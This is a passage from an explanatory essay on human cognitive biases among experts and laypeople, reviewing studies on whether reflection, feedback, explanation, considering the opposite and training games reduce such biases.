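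The four groups made similar progress in verbal reasoning, so the psychologists had not just become better at tests. Those who stayed on their courses had also started with similar scores on the statistical questions. At a second university, psychology students who studied subjects such as personality improved, but those who studied subjects such as physiology hardly did. These results suggest that people learn the particular rules their subject uses. However, only 18 chemists took the second test at Michigan, and the same small group of researchers did most of this work.

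Perkins and Nisbett therefore disagree less than they seem to. Students who learn a rule about samples tend to use it outside class, but most courses don't teach students to look for arguments against their own opinions. Even after a year of law school, 41 students in Perkins's study showed no statistically detectable increase in the number of arguments they gave for the other side, and they wrote less overall.

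### When experts go wrong

Even people who know a rule thoroughly can fail to use it. In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 84 people at meetings of psychologists, many of whom used statistics in their work. They described an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result, with a z score (a measure of how far a result is from what would be expected by chance alone) of 2.23. They then asked how likely a repeat with 10 people was to be significant, on a test that needs a z score of about 1.64.

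If the first result reflects the true size of the effect, the expected score for the smaller experiment is:

z = 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58

This is slightly below 1.64, so the chance of success is just under half. Tversky and Kahneman put it at 48%. The psychologists' median answer was 85%, and only nine gave a figure between 40% and 60%. They could presumably have done the calculation, but nothing in the question made them feel they needed to.

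Legal training doesn't remove anchoring. In a study published in 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked 52 legal professionals in Germany to sentence an imaginary shoplifter. Each participant rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who rolled 9 gave 7.81 months. The participants had seen the number come from the dice, so they can't have mistaken it for a colleague's opinion.

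Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that philosophers, including specialists in ethics, judged moral cases differently depending on which they saw first, by about as much as other people did. They gave several hundred philosophers pairs of well-known cases. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, and in another the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path.

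The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit judgements that the order had influenced. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to think about how they would respond if the cases were worded differently. This did not reduce the order effect, even among those who said they already had a stable opinion on such cases.

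In a 2022 paper, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists on five biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Expertise in ethics may therefore protect people a little, though much less than many philosophers had assumed.

In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts did not recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that they came from a famous case of mistaken identity. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one still called them a match.

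Five people are too few to show how often this happens. In 2017, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries and found that they tended to see bias as more of a problem for others than for themselves. Of these examiners, 71% considered bias a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% in their own speciality and 26% in their own judgements. Many also believed that they could avoid bias by deliberately setting their expectations aside.

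### When experts can trust their intuition

Gary Klein, who told the story of the fire commander, had spent his career studying experts whose quick judgements were good, while Kahneman had mostly studied people whose judgements were bad. They spent several years trying to work out why they disagreed, and in 2009 published a joint paper subtitled "A failure to disagree". They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

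Firefighters, nurses and chess players often meet both conditions. Weather forecasters do too, because they find out the next day whether it rained. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. People who predict political events decades ahead meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, so they recommend that other people look at the expert's environment and record instead.

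Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Anna could make a similar mistake with Tom. If she gives him the best work because she believes in him, he may do well and seem to confirm her judgement, but she will never see how Priya would have done with the same work.

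These conditions explain some of the experts' errors. Judges get no feedback showing that a sentence was two months too long, and philosophers never learn whether their answers to the trolley problem were right. Fingerprint examiners get plenty of practice, but they seldom find out for certain who left a print at a crime scene.

### Telling people to slow down

People may keep a wrong answer because nothing warns them that it is wrong. If so, telling them should be enough, as long as they know how to find the right answer. If they lack the knowledge, they need teaching, and a warning will only make them worry. If they are defending a view, more knowledge may just help them defend it, and they should benefit most from having to address opposing arguments. Researchers have tried all three kinds of remedy, so their results also test these explanations of why people make errors.

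The simplest remedy is to ask people to think harder. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave problems like the one about Linda to Americans recruited online. They told one group to give the first answer that came to mind, told another to reflect deeply, and let a third work at its own pace. Many earlier experiments had no group like the third, so they couldn't show whether slow thinking improved people's answers or rushing just made them worse.

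| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| None | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Rushing people lowered their scores by 6.7 percentage points, but asking them to reflect raised scores by only 2.7, a gain that was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. A small bonus for correct answers had a similarly modest effect. The warnings that Meyer and Frederick added to the bat-and-ball problem were just as unreliable.

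At least a day before giving people the harder problems, Lawson and colleagues tested whether they knew the rule behind each one. They asked two questions per rule, neither with a tempting wrong answer. For example, is Sally's car more likely to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers? Each correct answer multiplied a person's odds of solving the harder problem based on the same rule by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) to 64% (odds of 1.8 to 1). A correct answer about a different rule multiplied the odds by only 1.2.

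Knowing the specific rule therefore seems to matter more than general ability with such questions. Yet people who knew the rule gained no more from being told to reflect than people who didn't. Those who knew it may not have realised that the problem called for it, in which case extra time would not have helped.

### Feedback and explanation

Practice alone does little to correct bias. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in an hour, without feedback. Most (38) were still getting it wrong at the end. Fourteen had been right from the start, and ten worked it out along the way, always before the twentieth problem. After solving it slowly once or twice, people could usually give the right answer immediately.

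*You're wrong!* (Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys, 2020) tested whether a warning is enough to correct people's errors by telling them whether their answers were right. In two studies with three blocks of problems, feedback in the middle block produced no significant improvement on average beyond what came from repetition. The few people who did improve had tended to hesitate more over these problems beforehand. A poster by the same researchers, *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (2019), reports that people slowed down after feedback and showed more signs of doubt. They had noticed that something was wrong, but most could not work out what it was.

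This seems to conflict with Meyer and Frederick's finding that many more people solve the problem once they learn that 10 cents is wrong. But the participants in that study could try the same problem again, whereas Janssen's had to apply what they had learned to new problems. Janssen and colleagues also tested only 50 people in one study and 80 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

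Explaining the solution works much better. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) took a few minutes to explain, without algebra, why the answer to the bat-and-ball problem can't be 10 cents and why it is 5. In their second study, people read explanations for three versions of the problem. They gave correct final answers 15% of the time before the training and 63% afterwards, while an untrained group went from 6% to 12%.

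The researchers used the two-response method and found that correct first answers rose from 8% to 54% after training, almost as large an improvement as in final answers. People gave their first answers within eight seconds while remembering a pattern, so most of those who had learned from the training no longer had to correct themselves. Two months later, 34 of the trained group took the test again. Their final answers were correct 52% of the time, compared with 66% straight after the training and 12% before it.

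Some people might have learned only to halve the first number they thought of. The researchers tested this with a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. Someone who subtracted $2 and halved the result would answer 30 cents, but one ball costs 15 cents. Trained people improved on this problem by 27 percentage points and the others by 8. But the training did not improve answers to problems with a different structure, such as the one about machines and widgets.

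Five minutes is too short to teach anyone algebra, and Boissin and colleagues argue that people already had the mathematics from school and only needed to see that it applied. This fits the results better than a lack of warning or a lack of knowledge alone. Feedback by itself warns people that they are wrong, and school taught them the mathematics, but neither shows them that they have misread "more than" in the question. About 32% of the trained group still kept getting the problem wrong, but they were much less sure of their hurried wrong answers. Their confidence in those answers was 30 percentage points lower than in their answers to easy control problems, compared with 5 points lower before training.

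The same approach works for some other errors. Franca Agnoli and David Krantz reported in 1989 that people made fewer mistakes on problems like the one about Linda after learning to draw overlapping circles for the groups involved. In a master's thesis, Truong (2022) obtained the same result with a modified experiment, even when the purpose of the training was hidden. Truong also found that people could apply the lesson to new problems. Boissin and colleagues had less success training people to reject bad arguments with believable conclusions, as they reported in "No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?" (2023).

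### Considering the other side

Explanations like these are of little use when a question has no agreed answer or when people care which answer is right. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students who supported or opposed the death penalty to read two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. Without special instructions, students found the study that supported their view more convincing and became surer of that view. Asking them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study differently if it had produced the opposite result.

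The students who tried to be objective presumably thought they already were. The other instruction gave students a comparison they could make without first noticing any bias. It was also more specific than "think harder", and students received it as they made their judgements. The experiment doesn't show that they would remember to ask the question unprompted a month later.

Perkins found that school students can learn to do something similar. He taught 37 of them in 16 one-hour lessons, in which they practised finding reasons against their own position. They gave an average of 1.2 such reasons per issue before the lessons and 2.3 afterwards, on different issues. Students on a year-long debating course, who often had to argue for either side, gained one more argument for their own position but none against it. But Perkins tested the 37 students as soon as their course ended, when they knew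 what their teachers wanted, and he had no comparison group without lessons.

He also interviewed 20 high-school students and kept prompting them for more arguments, without suggesting any. At first they gave, on average, 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. The prompts produced another 4.9 for the other side, and when the students picked the two best opposing arguments, they mostly chose ones they had thought of only when pressed. So they could see the other side's case but had not looked for it. Yet most evidently gave these arguments little weight, since only three of the 20 changed their minds. Of the other 17, four became more confident in their view and one became less confident.

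Other people can supply those arguments without any training. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card problem. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier later found that a person with a correct answer and a good argument can usually persuade a group, even when the others are more confident. These results strongly support Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better when they argue with each other.

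Groups do well on such problems because their members can recognise the right answer when someone explains it. When no one can show which answer is right, a group whose members already lean one way often ends up leaning further that way. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect facts that only one member has. If Anna and two colleagues all enjoyed meeting Tom, discussing him may only make them surer of their good impression.

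### Does training carry over to real decisions?

In a 2015 study, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce several biases at once. In one of their computer games, the player searches for a missing neighbour and judges the evidence along the way. After each episode, the game explains the biases involved, shows the player how biased their own choices were and gives them more practice. Players' scores on tests of bias fell by more than 30% immediately, and were still more than 20% lower two or three months later. A half-hour video about the same biases helped less.

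The tests resembled the examples in the games, so players may only have learned to recognise that type of question. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore tested students when they did not expect it. In a 2019 study, 290 graduate students at a business school played one of the games either before or after they worked on a case for one of their courses. The case, modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, asked whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The data provided seemed to support racing, and students had to ask for the missing data to see the danger. Students who played the game first were about a fifth less likely to choose to race, and their written answers contained less one-sided reasoning.

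This is the best evidence that training against bias can improve a decision outside the laboratory. But the course timetable determined which students had the training first, so they were not assigned at random. The case was also a classroom exercise, which most students completed within a few weeks of the training. In 2021, Hans Korteling and colleagues searched for studies of lasting effects and found only twelve, just one of which tested whether training carried over to a different setting.

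The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Main result | Longest follow-up | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people to reflect | 62% correct, against 59% without the instruction | Same session | Not tested |
| Saying only "right" or "wrong" | No significant average gain | Same session | No clear gain even on similar problems |
| Explaining the bat-and-ball problem | From 15% to 63% correct | Two months | To the two-ball version, but not to other puzzles |
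| Teaching the law of large numbers | Statistical answers in 64% of cases, against 42% | Two weeks | Yes, to many everyday topics |
| Considering the opposite | Removed bias in judging evidence | Same session | Not tested |
| Lessons in arguing the other side | From 1.2 to 2.3 opposing arguments | End of the course | To new issues |
| Games about bias | More than 30% less bias | Two or three months | To one business case |

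Methods that only tell people to take care have the weakest results, which suggests that people need more than a warning. For errors that have a correct answer, teaching a rule or showing how it applies helps much more, even though many of the people who make these errors already know the rule. When people have a side, the most useful methods make them compare their judgement with the one they would have made from the opposite position. This is what we would expect if people defend their views mainly because they don't think of the other side. There seems to be more to it, though, since most of Perkins's 20 students kept their opinions after thinking about the other side at length.

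None of these studies shows that training helps people know why they reached a judgement. The students in Pronin and Kugler's study claimed less immunity to bias after they read about the limits of introspection, but that is a change in their general beliefs about themselves. A manager who has played the training games might reason better about engine failures and still wrongly think she chose Tom for his audits.

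Some procedures protect against bias whether or not anyone notices it. Forensic laboratories can have examiners record what they see in a print before they learn anything about the suspect. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman found that assessors' forecasts were poor, so he had interviewers ask factual questions about six separate traits and score each one before going on to the next, instead of forming an overall impression. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, but the sum of their six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, an overall rating that the interviewers made with their eyes closed, after scoring all six traits, also predicted performance much better than the old interviews.
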